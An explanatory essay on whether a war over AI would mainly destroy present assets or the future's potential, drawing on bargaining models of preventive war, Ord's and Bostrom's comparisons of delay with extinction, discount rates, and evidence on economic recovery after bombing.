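# What a war over AI would destroy: present assets or the future's potential

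## Why does it matter what a war over AI destroys?

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on a small number of very expensive physical assets. Companies train and run their AI systems in data centers, which house large numbers of specialized chips and the power and cooling they need. Factories called fabs make the chips, and a large share of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. People in the field call the computing power that all this provides "compute". An enemy could bomb, sabotage or seize any of these assets, but an owner with enough money and time could probably rebuild most of them.

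The main reason to fight over compute is what it might lead to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether states might agree to a moratorium, lists breakthroughs in science, medicine and economic productivity among the possible benefits of superintelligence. It also cites experts' warnings that people could lose control of it.

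A war over AI puts two things at risk. One is present assets, meaning the people, buildings, machines, chips, data and institutions that exist now. The other is the future's potential, meaning the value that people could still realize, including whatever advanced AI would add. Some writers hope that the promise of an AI-enriched future will give people too much to lose by fighting. That hope might be sound for a war that would end civilization but quite unsound for one that would burn down some data centers.

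### Why states might fight

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. A state that alone possessed it might overwhelm the others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Rivals who saw this coming would have a motive for preventive war, which is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. There are precedents for the thought, if not for the deed: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. (Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather have states deter one another by threatening sabotage.)

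*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage against its adversaries. Such a promise is hard to make believable if the adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain that advantage and use it against them. If they are unsure, which the paper treats as more realistic, the promise could be enough to keep them from attacking.

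Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and strikes on data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the two leading AI countries are the United States and China. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to keep a rival from gaining ground. They think a visible "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in a fast, self-reinforcing cycle, would make a repeat more likely.

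### Drexler's argument for sharing

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, sees the same prospect as a reason for peace. Drexler (2018) made this case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, and he published a fuller version in 2024 as an essay with the same title. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", an economics term for a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

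He begins with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so their interests are directly opposed. He then supposes that the value of resources is logarithmic, which means each doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. If the stock then grows by 50% and one actor grabs 90% of it, the other ends up much poorer than before, but if it grows by a factor of 1,000, even the actor left with a tenth is far richer than at the start.

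The table below gives a numerical example in which each actor starts with half of a stock of 1. An actor's score is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which its holdings have grown, so each tenfold increase adds one point.

| Share of the new total | Holdings after 50% growth | Score | Holdings after thousandfold growth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | +0.18 | 500 | +3.00 |
| 90% | 1.35 | +0.43 | 900 | +3.26 |
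| 10% | 0.15 | −0.52 | 100 | +2.30 |

With modest growth, taking 90% of the total more than doubles the score that a fair split would bring. With thousandfold growth, it raises the score by less than a tenth. Drexler concludes that getting a decent share of the expansion matters much more than getting a bigger share than the other side. He also argues that trying to take nearly everything invites resistance, and the losses from conflict could easily outweigh such a small gain.

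The first half of this argument has a weakness, which Drexler concedes in a footnote. Taking 90% instead of 50% adds about 0.26 to the score in both columns. Under purely logarithmic utility, that gain stays the same however rich the parties get, so growth doesn't reduce the temptation in absolute terms. Drexler answers that people judge prospects from their current circumstances. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about getting $200,000 instead, and much less about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. That seems right about personal consumption, but it is a psychological claim added to the utility function, and it isn't obvious that it applies to governments.

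The part of the argument about risk holds without such support, provided the war destroys the growth itself. Suppose a grab for 90% either succeeds or starts a war that leaves both sides with only what they have today, which scores zero. If growth would be thousandfold, a chance of war of about 8% is enough to make the grab a bad bet. If growth would be only 50%, the chance would have to reach about 59%. A sensible actor should therefore accept less risk of war when there is more growth to lose.

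Drexler's example of a loss from conflict is "global destruction", but many wars would destroy far less, and the calculation changes if resources expand anyway. Suppose a war destroys nothing and gives the winner 90% of resources and the loser 10%. Under logarithmic utility, an actor should prefer this gamble to an even split if its chance of winning exceeds about 73%, whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold. Now suppose the war also destroys half of everything that exists today, and the whole loss is subtracted from the winner's share. If resources grow a thousandfold, the winner ends up with 899.5 times today's resources instead of 900, which hardly changes the threshold. The actor still has some reason for restraint because logarithmic utility makes it averse to gambles, but abundance doesn't add to that reason.

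A further difficulty is that abundance, as Drexler admits, does little to change how much some people value power over others. He asserts that a stable defense is possible even when resources are very unequal, but says this needs more investigation. If the holder of 90% can conquer the holder of 10%, the score of +2.30 in the bottom row is wrong, and the fear behind preventive war returns in full.

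### How much abundance to expect

Economists would not forecast thousandfold growth. At the 3.5% a year that Drexler cites as typical for the world economy, it would take about 200 years.

Progress could be much faster if AI does the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They argue that total research effort would therefore grow much faster once AI matches human researchers. They estimate that fitting a century's worth of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase in cognitive research effort, allowing generously for delays from physical experiments and equipment. Their low projection is a ten-billion-fold increase in the ten years after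 AI matches human researchers. They also expect that human labor will no longer limit industry once robots can build robots and factories. Solar collectors over less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could then raise energy use a hundredfold, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more than that.

Others expect very little growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios ranging from growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers possible, to a total gain of about 1.25% over ten years. At 30% a year, a thousandfold expansion would take about 26 years.

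Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change the economy. But they also cite a 2023 survey of AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This disagreement matters for war and peace because leaders act on the future they expect. A government that expects little from AI has little to lose by fighting, but it also has little reason to fight over AI.

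### What bargaining models count as the cost of war

Fearon also wrote *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the article from which most formal work on this question descends. It examines why states fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing beforehand on a division. In its simplest example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

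If the prize is 1,000 times larger and the cost stays the same, fighting over $100,000 at a cost of $20 is worth $49,980 to each side. Both sides still prefer some peaceful deals to fighting, but these deals span only $40 of the $100,000, where before they spanned $40 of $100. If each side believes it has a 51% chance of winning, no deal satisfies both, though some deals still would with the original $100. Fearon says that his cost term measures the cost of war relative to the possible benefits, so it shrinks as the prize grows, even if the war is the same. Estimates of who would win may well diverge in an AI race because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

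Models of preventive war stretch this over time. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* by Liu and Wen (2021), a rising state and a declining state divide a pie of size 1 in every period, forever. The model is chiefly about trade wars, though the authors say that one can also read "war" literally. The winner takes the entire future flow of pies, and each side pays a fixed cost once. If p is the declining state's chance of winning, c its cost, and δ the discount factor (the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to next period's pie compared with this one's), its expected payoff from war is

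p / (1 − δ) − c.

Each state's payoff from war is its chance of winning times the present value of the whole future, minus a one-time cost. The rising state's chance of winning is 1 − p, where p is the other state's chance, and each state has its own cost. If the discount factor δ is 0.95 and a period is a year, the whole future is worth 20 annual pies. A state with a 60% chance of winning expects 12 pies minus its cost, c.

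Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 60% to 57% next year and then stay there. By Liu and Wen's formula, it keeps the peace only if it would lose at least 3.4 years' worth of everything the two states are dividing by going to war. The threshold is this high because the rising state cannot commit to being generous later, and each year it will offer just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. Fearon likewise concludes that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

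But Liu and Wen's model also includes a different kind of loss. A trade barrier can hold the pie below its full size, and war makes the barrier permanent, so the gains from removing it never arrive. If the barrier keeps the pie at nine-tenths of its potential and the other numbers stay the same, war wins the declining state 60% of a permanently smaller flow, worth 10.8. If the state instead waits a year for the barrier to go and then takes the share that a 57% chance of winning would secure, it gets slightly more, 10.83. It therefore stays at peace even if it would lose almost nothing else by fighting. The prospect of losing a tenth of the future is enough to deter war, which otherwise took a one-time loss of 3.4 whole pies. Liu and Wen acknowledge that assuming war destroys such gains forever may be too strong, but say their results hold if war makes the gains sufficiently less likely.

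Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, builds the lasting loss into war itself. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the whole flow, so the payoff becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

He calls this perhaps the more natural assumption, because a one-time cost becomes negligible relative to the total as states care more about the future. If states are very patient and war has a one-time cost, any lasting shift of power toward the rival is enough to cause war. In Powell's version, the shift in the chance of winning has to exceed d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the future that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the future, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

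A valuable future can also be a motive for fighting. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that a side can gain more from war than from peace even when both sides see the situation clearly, because an advantage won now compounds over time, and a peaceful settlement gives up the chance of a permanent lead. Superintelligence, as Hendrycks et al. describe it, is close to a perfect example of such an advantage.

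### Four outcomes

So whether AI abundance restrains states depends on what a given war would do to the future, and c and d are too crude to describe that. The table divides the possibilities into four outcomes. Its last column gives the expected payoff from war for a state with probability p of winning, considering each outcome separately.

| Outcome | What happens | Payoff from war |
|---|---|---|
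| Loss of present assets | War kills people and destroys things that exist now, but the future arrives on time and undiminished | p / (1 − δ) − c |
| Delay | The same future arrives T years later | δ^T × p / (1 − δ) |
| Lasting reduction | Civilization goes on, but its future is permanently worse than it would have been | p(1 − d) / (1 − δ) |
| Erasure | Extinction, or a collapse from which there is no recovery, ends the future's potential for good | 0 |

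The term c combines deaths and wrecked capital, which need separate counts because an economy can replace a fab but not the dead. The outcomes can also occur together. A strike on a data center destroys present assets, and it also causes delay if the work done there stops and no one else continues it. Drexler's "global destruction" is erasure, and the frozen trade barrier in Liu and Wen's model is a lasting reduction. None of these models has a term for delay, although an attacker who bombs a rival's data centers would mainly be hoping to cause it.

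## How much worse is losing the future than reaching it late?

A three-year setback to AI and the end of civilization would both deprive people of some of the future, but the end of civilization would clearly be worse. How much worse depends mainly on how long the future would otherwise last and how much weight we give to later years and unborn people. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a way to calculate the difference in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*.

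### The future as an area under a curve

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve whose height at time t, v(t), is the value that humanity realizes per year. The curve starts today at height v0 and ends at height vτ after τ years, the time humanity has left. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height times τ. What v measures depends on one's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, it is all the happiness at a given moment minus all the suffering. On other theories, it can also include knowledge, art or equality.

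A delay of T years shifts the curve to the right and fills the gap with T more years at today's level. (Ord works out the effect of advancing progress and notes that a delay has the same effect with the sign reversed.) The loss depends on how humanity's future will eventually end.

Suppose that something outside human control, such as the death of the sun, fixes the end date. Humanity then spends T extra years at today's level, goes through the same history as before, and runs out of time before the last T years of it. It gains about v0 × T and loses about vτ × T, so the delay costs

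(vτ − v0) × T.

Now suppose that the end date moves with progress. A simple case is a technology that leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. A delay postpones the discovery and the extinction along with everything else, so nothing drops off the end. Humanity has T more years at today's level, and the delay *adds* about

v0 × T.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares speeding up progress, when doing so also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. Ord counts asteroids and supervolcanoes among the ends whose timing is fixed, and nuclear war and the premature exhaustion of resources among those that come sooner if progress speeds up. He doesn't say which kind is more likely.

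Both formulas are approximations that work when v changes little over T years. They also assume the years of waiting are as good as the present. Years of fighting and rebuilding would be worse, and that shortfall is part of a war's present losses.

### Three years in numbers

Suppose the value of each year is 1 today, rises to 1,000 early on, and stays there until a fixed end 10,000 years from now, for a total of about 10 million. Delaying the rise by three years loses (1,000 − 1) × 3 = 2,997, or about 0.03% of the total. A war with a 1-in-3,300 chance of erasing the future would have about the same expected loss. If the delay also postpones the end by three years, the total instead rises by 3, which is too small to matter.

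How delay compares with erasure depends mostly on how long the future lasts. If value rises only to 10, a three-year delay loses 0.027% of the total, almost the same share. But if the future lasts just 100 years, the delay loses 3%, as much as a 1-in-33 chance of erasure. If it lasts a million years, the delay is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 330,000. An AI that makes life vastly better therefore increases the loss from delay and the loss from erasure by nearly the same factor, so the ratio between them changes little.

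A delay would matter more if value kept growing exponentially until the end. With growth of 2% a year, a three-year delay would make every later moment about 6% less valuable, however long the future lasted. Ord doubts that value can grow like that for long. He suggests that physical limits might allow cubic growth instead, as civilization spreads through space in all directions. A three-year delay would then reduce the value of a 10,000-year future by about 0.12%, which is four times the original figure but still tiny.

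Waiting can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose the world runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of erasure every year until advanced AI arrives, and almost none afterwards. Three more years of waiting would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk, which costs ten times as much as the lateness does. (If AI is the main danger, delay might reduce the risk instead, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of pausing AI, finds earlier months of delay worth more than later ones.)

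The loss from a lasting reduction in the future's value is the fraction lost times the value of the whole future. Making the future permanently 1% worse is therefore as bad as a 1% chance of erasure, and about 33 times as bad as the three-year delay. But Ord warns that many changes that look permanent are not. If later generations would repair the damage, the loss is temporary and much smaller. Erasure can't be repaired, because it leaves nobody to make the repairs.

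### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to start the study of existential risk, had already made the comparison on a cosmic scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. He uses an estimate from the technical literature that each star could power 10^42 computer operations per second, and assumes that simulating a human mind needs about 10^17. Each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster would therefore lose about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives per second.

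Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, although the losses from delay seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He calculates that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom's paper used "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but writers now usually apply it to the loss from extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, an Effective Altruism Forum topic page.

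A reader who doubts every number about the supercluster can still accept much of the argument. In the 10,000-year example, one percentage point of risk is as bad as about 100 years of delay, and few people expect a war to set AI back that long.

### Counting later years for less

Ord and Bostrom give a year of happiness in the distant future the same weight as a year of happiness now. Economists usually discount future benefits by multiplying a benefit t years away by e^(−rt), where r is the annual discount rate. At 5%, a benefit's weight halves with about every 14 years of delay.

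Suppose AI will bring a constant flow of gains worth g per year, starting s years from now and continuing indefinitely. Its present value is

g × e^(−rs) / r.

A delay of T years multiplies this by e^(−rT), so it costs the share

1 − e^(−rT)

of the gains, whatever their size or starting date. (The factor δ^T in the earlier table of outcomes is the same thing in different notation.) At 5%, a three-year delay costs 14% of the gains, so losing them altogether is only about seven times as bad.

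The choice of discount rate therefore matters a great deal. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that macroeconomic models typically use about 5% a year. Experiments on individuals suggest much higher rates, averaging about 33% in one meta-analysis, though the estimates vary enormously. The British government currently uses 3.5% to appraise public projects. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends cutting this to 3%, and using 1.5% for projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness or protection in wartime. WDEZ, a radio station's news site, reported that the Treasury would make the cut to 3%.

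| Annual rate | Where it comes from | Share of gains lost in a three-year delay | How many times worse it is to lose them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Average in experiments on individuals | 63% | 1.6 |
| 5% | Typical macroeconomic models | 14% | 7 |
| 3% | Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 9% | 12 |
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | 4.4% | 23 |
| 0.5% | British allowance for pure time preference | 1.5% | 67 |
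| 0.1% | A 1-in-1,000 annual risk of extinction | 0.3% | 334 |

The calculations hold each rate constant forever, although Freeman and Groom would lower theirs for dates more than 30 years away.

The higher rates are hard to justify for this purpose. Of the 3.5 percentage points in the current British rate, two reflect an expectation that people will be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. Ord points out that this is a reason to discount money, but his curve already measures value. Another half point is for pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives a plausible range of 0% to 1% for it. The remaining percentage point allows for catastrophic risk.

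Standard discount rates also suit small changes better than enormous ones. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on them for projects that could transform the economy, or for effects more than 125 years away, where a tiny difference in the rate greatly changes the answer. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, they suggest methods that put a value on keeping options open.

Whether pure time preference should be zero is a moral question, and most moral philosophers think it should be. Ord adds that, in experiments, people are roughly indifferent to when benefits arrive if they go to others, whatever they prefer for themselves. But some experts would also consider market returns. The *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* cites surveys that asked how governments should choose a discount rate for the very long term. On average, economists gave 61.5% of the weight to justice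 toward future generations and the rest to forecast returns on financial assets, while philosophers gave justice 78.5%.

Someone who rejects pure time preference still has a reason to discount future benefits, because humanity might not survive to enjoy them. Growiec and Prettner show that, for a planner who cares about all generations equally and expects a constant population, the discount rate equals the annual risk of extinction. They conclude that people who come to believe extinction is likelier become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it, unless they trust that a particular measure would work. Similarly, a government that expects humanity to destroy itself within a century or so anyway has less to lose from a war that might do it now. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, losing the future is only about 34 times as bad as a three-year delay, compared with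 over 300 times at 0.1%.

A discount rate can also hide the difference between an end date that is fixed and one that moves with progress. If progress brings the end closer, a patient observer welcomes a delay because it adds years. An observer who discounts the future heavily still counts the delay as a loss, because the good years come later and the end is too far off to matter. Ord calls the resulting case for speed "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" and finds it troubling.

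### The expected cost of a war

The expected cost of a war is then roughly

L + sF + kF + qF.

L is the present loss of lives and capital, and F is the value of the future. The share of F lost to delay is s, the share lost to a lasting reduction is k, and the chance that the war erases the future is q. The sum overstates the total loss, since a future that the war erases cannot also arrive late, but the error is small when the shares are small.

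If AI makes the future richer, the last three terms grow in proportion and L stays the same. If AI makes the future longer instead, the losses from lasting reduction and possible erasure still grow, but the loss from delay does not, provided there is no discounting. In the example with a long plateau, the share s is about T/τ, so it shrinks as fast as F grows. If the end date moves with progress, the delay term becomes a small gain that doesn't depend on how good the future will be.

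The next table applies this to a future that reaches the thousandfold level 20 years from now. One unit is what the whole world now enjoys in a year.

| | No discounting, 10,000 years | Discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 10,000,000 | 7,400 |
| Cost of a three-year delay | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a 1% lasting reduction | 100,000 | 74 |
| Cost of a 1% chance of erasure | 100,000 | 74 |

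Without discounting, a 1% chance of erasure is about 33 times as bad as the delay, but at a 5% discount rate, the delay is about 14 times as bad as that chance. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a war and still disagree about whether the delay or the chance of erasure is worse. The one that discounts the future more might even risk civilization to avoid a setback of a few years.

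In both columns, the loss from delay alone is far greater than everything the world now enjoys in a year, but this result depends on the thousandfold gain. If AI adds 1.25% to today's level, as in the lowest of the earlier growth scenarios, then at 5% a three-year delay loses only about what the world now enjoys in five days. In that case, almost any war would do more damage through its present losses than through the delay.

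### If only existing people count

Most of the value in these examples belongs to people who don't exist yet. On a person-affecting view, morality is concerned with people who exist or will exist, and someone who never comes into being has lost nothing. Bostrom considered this view in the 2003 paper. If nobody now alive could live to see the cosmic riches, existing people would lose an average of perhaps 40 years each to extinction. He places that loss in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, as something terrible but not more important than everything else combined. If some of them could live that long, they would have a huge stake in humanity's survival, but they would also need the future to come before they died of old age.

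Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on the case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If launching it at once would kill everyone with probability x, the launch still raises life expectancy when

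(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%.

Bostrom's 97% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people discount their own future years at 3%, it falls to about 44%, because centuries of extra life then count for little. If people are averse to gambling with their lives, the best wait is somewhat longer.

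His model also estimates the harm from delay. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year until superintelligence arrives. About 7% of people would therefore die during a three-year delay, lowering average life expectancy by about 98 years. Immediate extinction, which would take away all 1,400 years, is then only about 14 times as bad.

The assumed death rate is much too high for the near future. It gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive are young and will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 186 million people would die in three years, or 2.3% of a world population of a little over eight billion. With that figure, the delay reduces life expectancy by about 29 years per person, and extinction is nearly 50 times as bad as the delay.

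Mortality acts here like a discount rate. Growiec and Prettner argue more generally that a selfish individual discounts the future for both the risk of dying and the risk of human extinction, while someone who cares about descendants as much as about living people can ignore the risk of dying. For the utilitarian in Bostrom's 2003 paper, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For existing people in the 2026 model, the same reduction is worth a delay of about five months, or about a year and a half at the actual death rate.

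The person-affecting view also changes how much is lost when people die in war. Someone killed shortly before a successful superintelligence arrives loses an expected 1,400 years of life instead of 40, so L also grows with the value of the future. Even a strike that killed nobody could do great harm if it set back the whole world's progress toward a safe superintelligence. With a three-year setback, up to 186 million people might die who could otherwise have lived to benefit from it. This is an upper bound, since superintelligence might arrive later than hoped or fail to stop aging, and a strike on one country's data centers might leave its rivals' progress intact.

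In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to nearly everything about Bostrom's 2026 paper. He says it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like such odds of dying for a chance to live to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, because he thinks a decision this momentous should have the backing of a solid majority of the world's population.

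Bostrom grants part of this. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to cover the impersonal perspective too, but that the work "might never get done". When a commenter complained that the paper's calculation assumed away almost all the moral problems, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and sees it as one possible part of a more complex view. Haggstrom's objection about consent also applies to war, because most of the people whom a war over AI might kill, or deprive of the future, would have had no say in starting it.

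### Averages, diminishing returns and short horizons

Ord's area under the curve assumes that value adds up over time. On some theories, it doesn't. If what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, then erasure is bad only if the lost lives would have been better than the average so far. Losing a future with a thousand times more people, each living exactly as well as the average person up to now, would leave that average unchanged.

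Ord's framework also excludes the view that additional lives matter less as the total number of lives grows. That view can make erasure even worse compared with delay. Suppose, as a rough test, that the worth of the whole future is the base-10 logarithm of its total value, so that 10 million units score 7 and a single unit scores 0. A three-year delay lowers the score by only 0.00013, because it takes a little from a very large total. A war that left one unit would lower it by 7. The delay is then as bad as a 1 in 54,000 chance of such a war, compared with 1 in 3,300 without the logarithm.

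Short political horizons matter more in practice. A leader who thinks only ten years ahead and expects the gains from AI to begin in five counts only five years of gains. A three-year delay removes 60% of them, so losing them all is only 1.7 times as bad. If the leader expects the gains to begin in 12 years, they fall beyond the ten-year horizon, and this leader counts neither their delay nor their loss.

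Erasure would still kill everyone, so even a leader who looks only ten years ahead has a strong reason to avoid it. That reason is to protect people alive now, and it was just as strong before anyone expected much from AI. The AI-enriched future adds to it only if leaders care about years when they will probably be out of office. Growiec and Prettner see little sign that they do, and observe that governments mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were close to zero.

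## Do economies regain what war destroys?

Bombing a factory destroys a present asset, and it also reduces the future's potential if output never returns to its prewar path. If output soon recovers, the damage counts only toward L, the present-loss term in the expected loss from a war. Two standard models of economic growth predict different outcomes, and the wars of the last 150 years offer some evidence.

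### Two models of rebuilding

In the model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × (AN)^(2/3).

K is capital, N is the number of workers, and A measures how productive technology makes them. The exponent of one third is roughly capital's share of national income. Losing half the capital cuts output by about 21%, since 0.5^(1/3) is about 0.79. Output falls by less than capital because the same workers are still there and get more out of each remaining machine.

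The economy then rebuilds. If people save a fixed share of output, investment falls by 21%, but the amount needed to replace worn-out capital falls by half, so the rest adds to the capital stock. With depreciation of 5% a year, population growth of 1% and technical progress of 2%, half the gap in output closes in about 12 years.

In an AK model, output is simply proportional to capital:

Y = A × K.

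Losing half the capital now halves output, saving and depreciation. The economy keeps growing at its old rate but from half the base, so it never regains its old path. At 2% growth, it stays about 35 years behind.

The table shows output after the loss of half the capital, as a percentage of what it would have been without that loss. The middle column is an in-between case in which capital's share is two thirds.

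| Years after the loss | Solow, capital's share one third | Solow, capital's share two thirds | AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| 12 | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| 25 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 89% | 50% |

The choice of growth model can determine whether the prospect of destruction deters war. In the earlier example from Liu and Wen, a declining state kept the peace only if it would lose at least 3.4 years' worth of everything the two states were dividing. With the same discount factor, destroying half the capital in the Solow model, with the usual one-third capital share, means losing about two years' worth, which wouldn't deter the state even if it bore the whole loss. In the AK model, the same destruction permanently halves the flow being divided, and in Powell's version of the problem no shift of power is then large enough to cause war.

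An AK economy at half its old path is also 35 years behind it, so its loss could count as either a lasting reduction or a delay. Which description fits depends on how growth ends. If value levels off for 10,000 years, as in the earlier example, the economy reaches the plateau 35 years late and loses about 0.35% of the total. It would lose half the total only if exponential growth continued to the end, which Ord doubts is possible. The delay equals the time the economy takes to double, so faster growth shortens it, to less than three years at 30% a year.

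### Bombed cities and districts

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, by Davis and Weinstein, uses the American bombing of Japan to test whether a huge but temporary shock permanently changes the relative sizes of cities. It uses deaths and destroyed buildings per head to estimate how bombing changed the population of each of 303 cities between 1940 and 1947, and compares that change with the city's growth from 1947 to 1960. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities recovered none of the loss, and −1 that they recovered all of it. The estimate was −1.05. After adjusting for each city's growth before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so recovery took between 15 and 20 years.

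In most of these cities, the bombing destroyed homes on a far larger scale than it killed people, and the survivors could go back. But the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, by Davis and Weinstein's figures, which they consider underestimates. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) found that Hiroshima's internal structure also recovered within five years. The paper attributes this to strong agglomeration forces, meaning the advantages of being near other people and businesses, but its model also allows a different equilibrium, so the recovery may not have been inevitable.

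Vietnam was much poorer than Japan and was bombed more heavily. Bombing might push a very poor region into a poverty trap, in which people have too little left to save and invest, so the region stays poor. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts, using American military records of the bombs, missiles and rockets dropped on each.

Comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts directly could mislead, because the United States may have chosen targets that were already poorer or richer. Miguel and Roland therefore estimated the effect of bombing using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South. The great powers had drawn that line in 1954 for reasons unrelated to local economic prospects, and the bombing was heaviest near it. They estimated that going from no bombing to the average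 amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, when the national average was 41%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. They found no lasting harm to literacy or access to electricity either.

Vietnam's more heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s. Over the next decade, an average amount of bombing was associated with consumption growth about one percentage point a year faster, much as the Solow model predicts. This resilience may have a limit, because Miguel and Roland saw hints of lasting poverty in Quang Tri, a province where only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. They excluded its worst-hit district from the analysis as an outlier.

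Both studies compare places within one country, so neither can show what the country as a whole lost. If the war had made every Vietnamese district equally poorer, Miguel and Roland's method would have found no effect. They note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, but call it speculative to blame the war for this gap. Davis and Weinstein measure population, and a city can regain its place among other cities even if everyone in the country is poorer.

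### How much whole countries regain

National data show a less complete recovery. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) applies a statistical model to records of consumer spending per person in 24 countries, beginning between 1890 and 1914, to separate temporary losses from permanent ones. In the average disaster, consumption falls by about 30% over six years, and roughly half of that fall is never reversed. At 2% annual growth, a permanent loss of 15% is equivalent to a delay of about eight years.

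Losses varied widely around the average. In France, the lasting loss from the Second World War was only about 7%, or less than four years of growth. For South Korea, the model treats 1940 to 1960 as a single disaster covering both the world war and the Korean War, and estimates a lasting loss of 48%. That is a delay of about 33 years, close to the AK example.

But this isn't good evidence that destroyed capital never comes back. The 53 disasters include depressions and financial crises as well as wars. The Great Depression left American consumption 14% lower in the long run, even though it involved no wartime destruction. The model also allows each country's growth trend to change in 1946, and the estimated trend rose in most countries. If some of the rapid growth after 1945 was recovery rather than a higher trend, the model overstates the lasting losses.

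A newer study, *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), tracks output, capital and productivity separately, using data on 60 economies and wars since 1870. It finds that when the dead, wounded, missing and captured amount to 2% of the prewar population of a country where the fighting takes place, that country's output falls nearly 10% below trend after about four years and is still 5% below after eight. Full recovery takes about 12 years.

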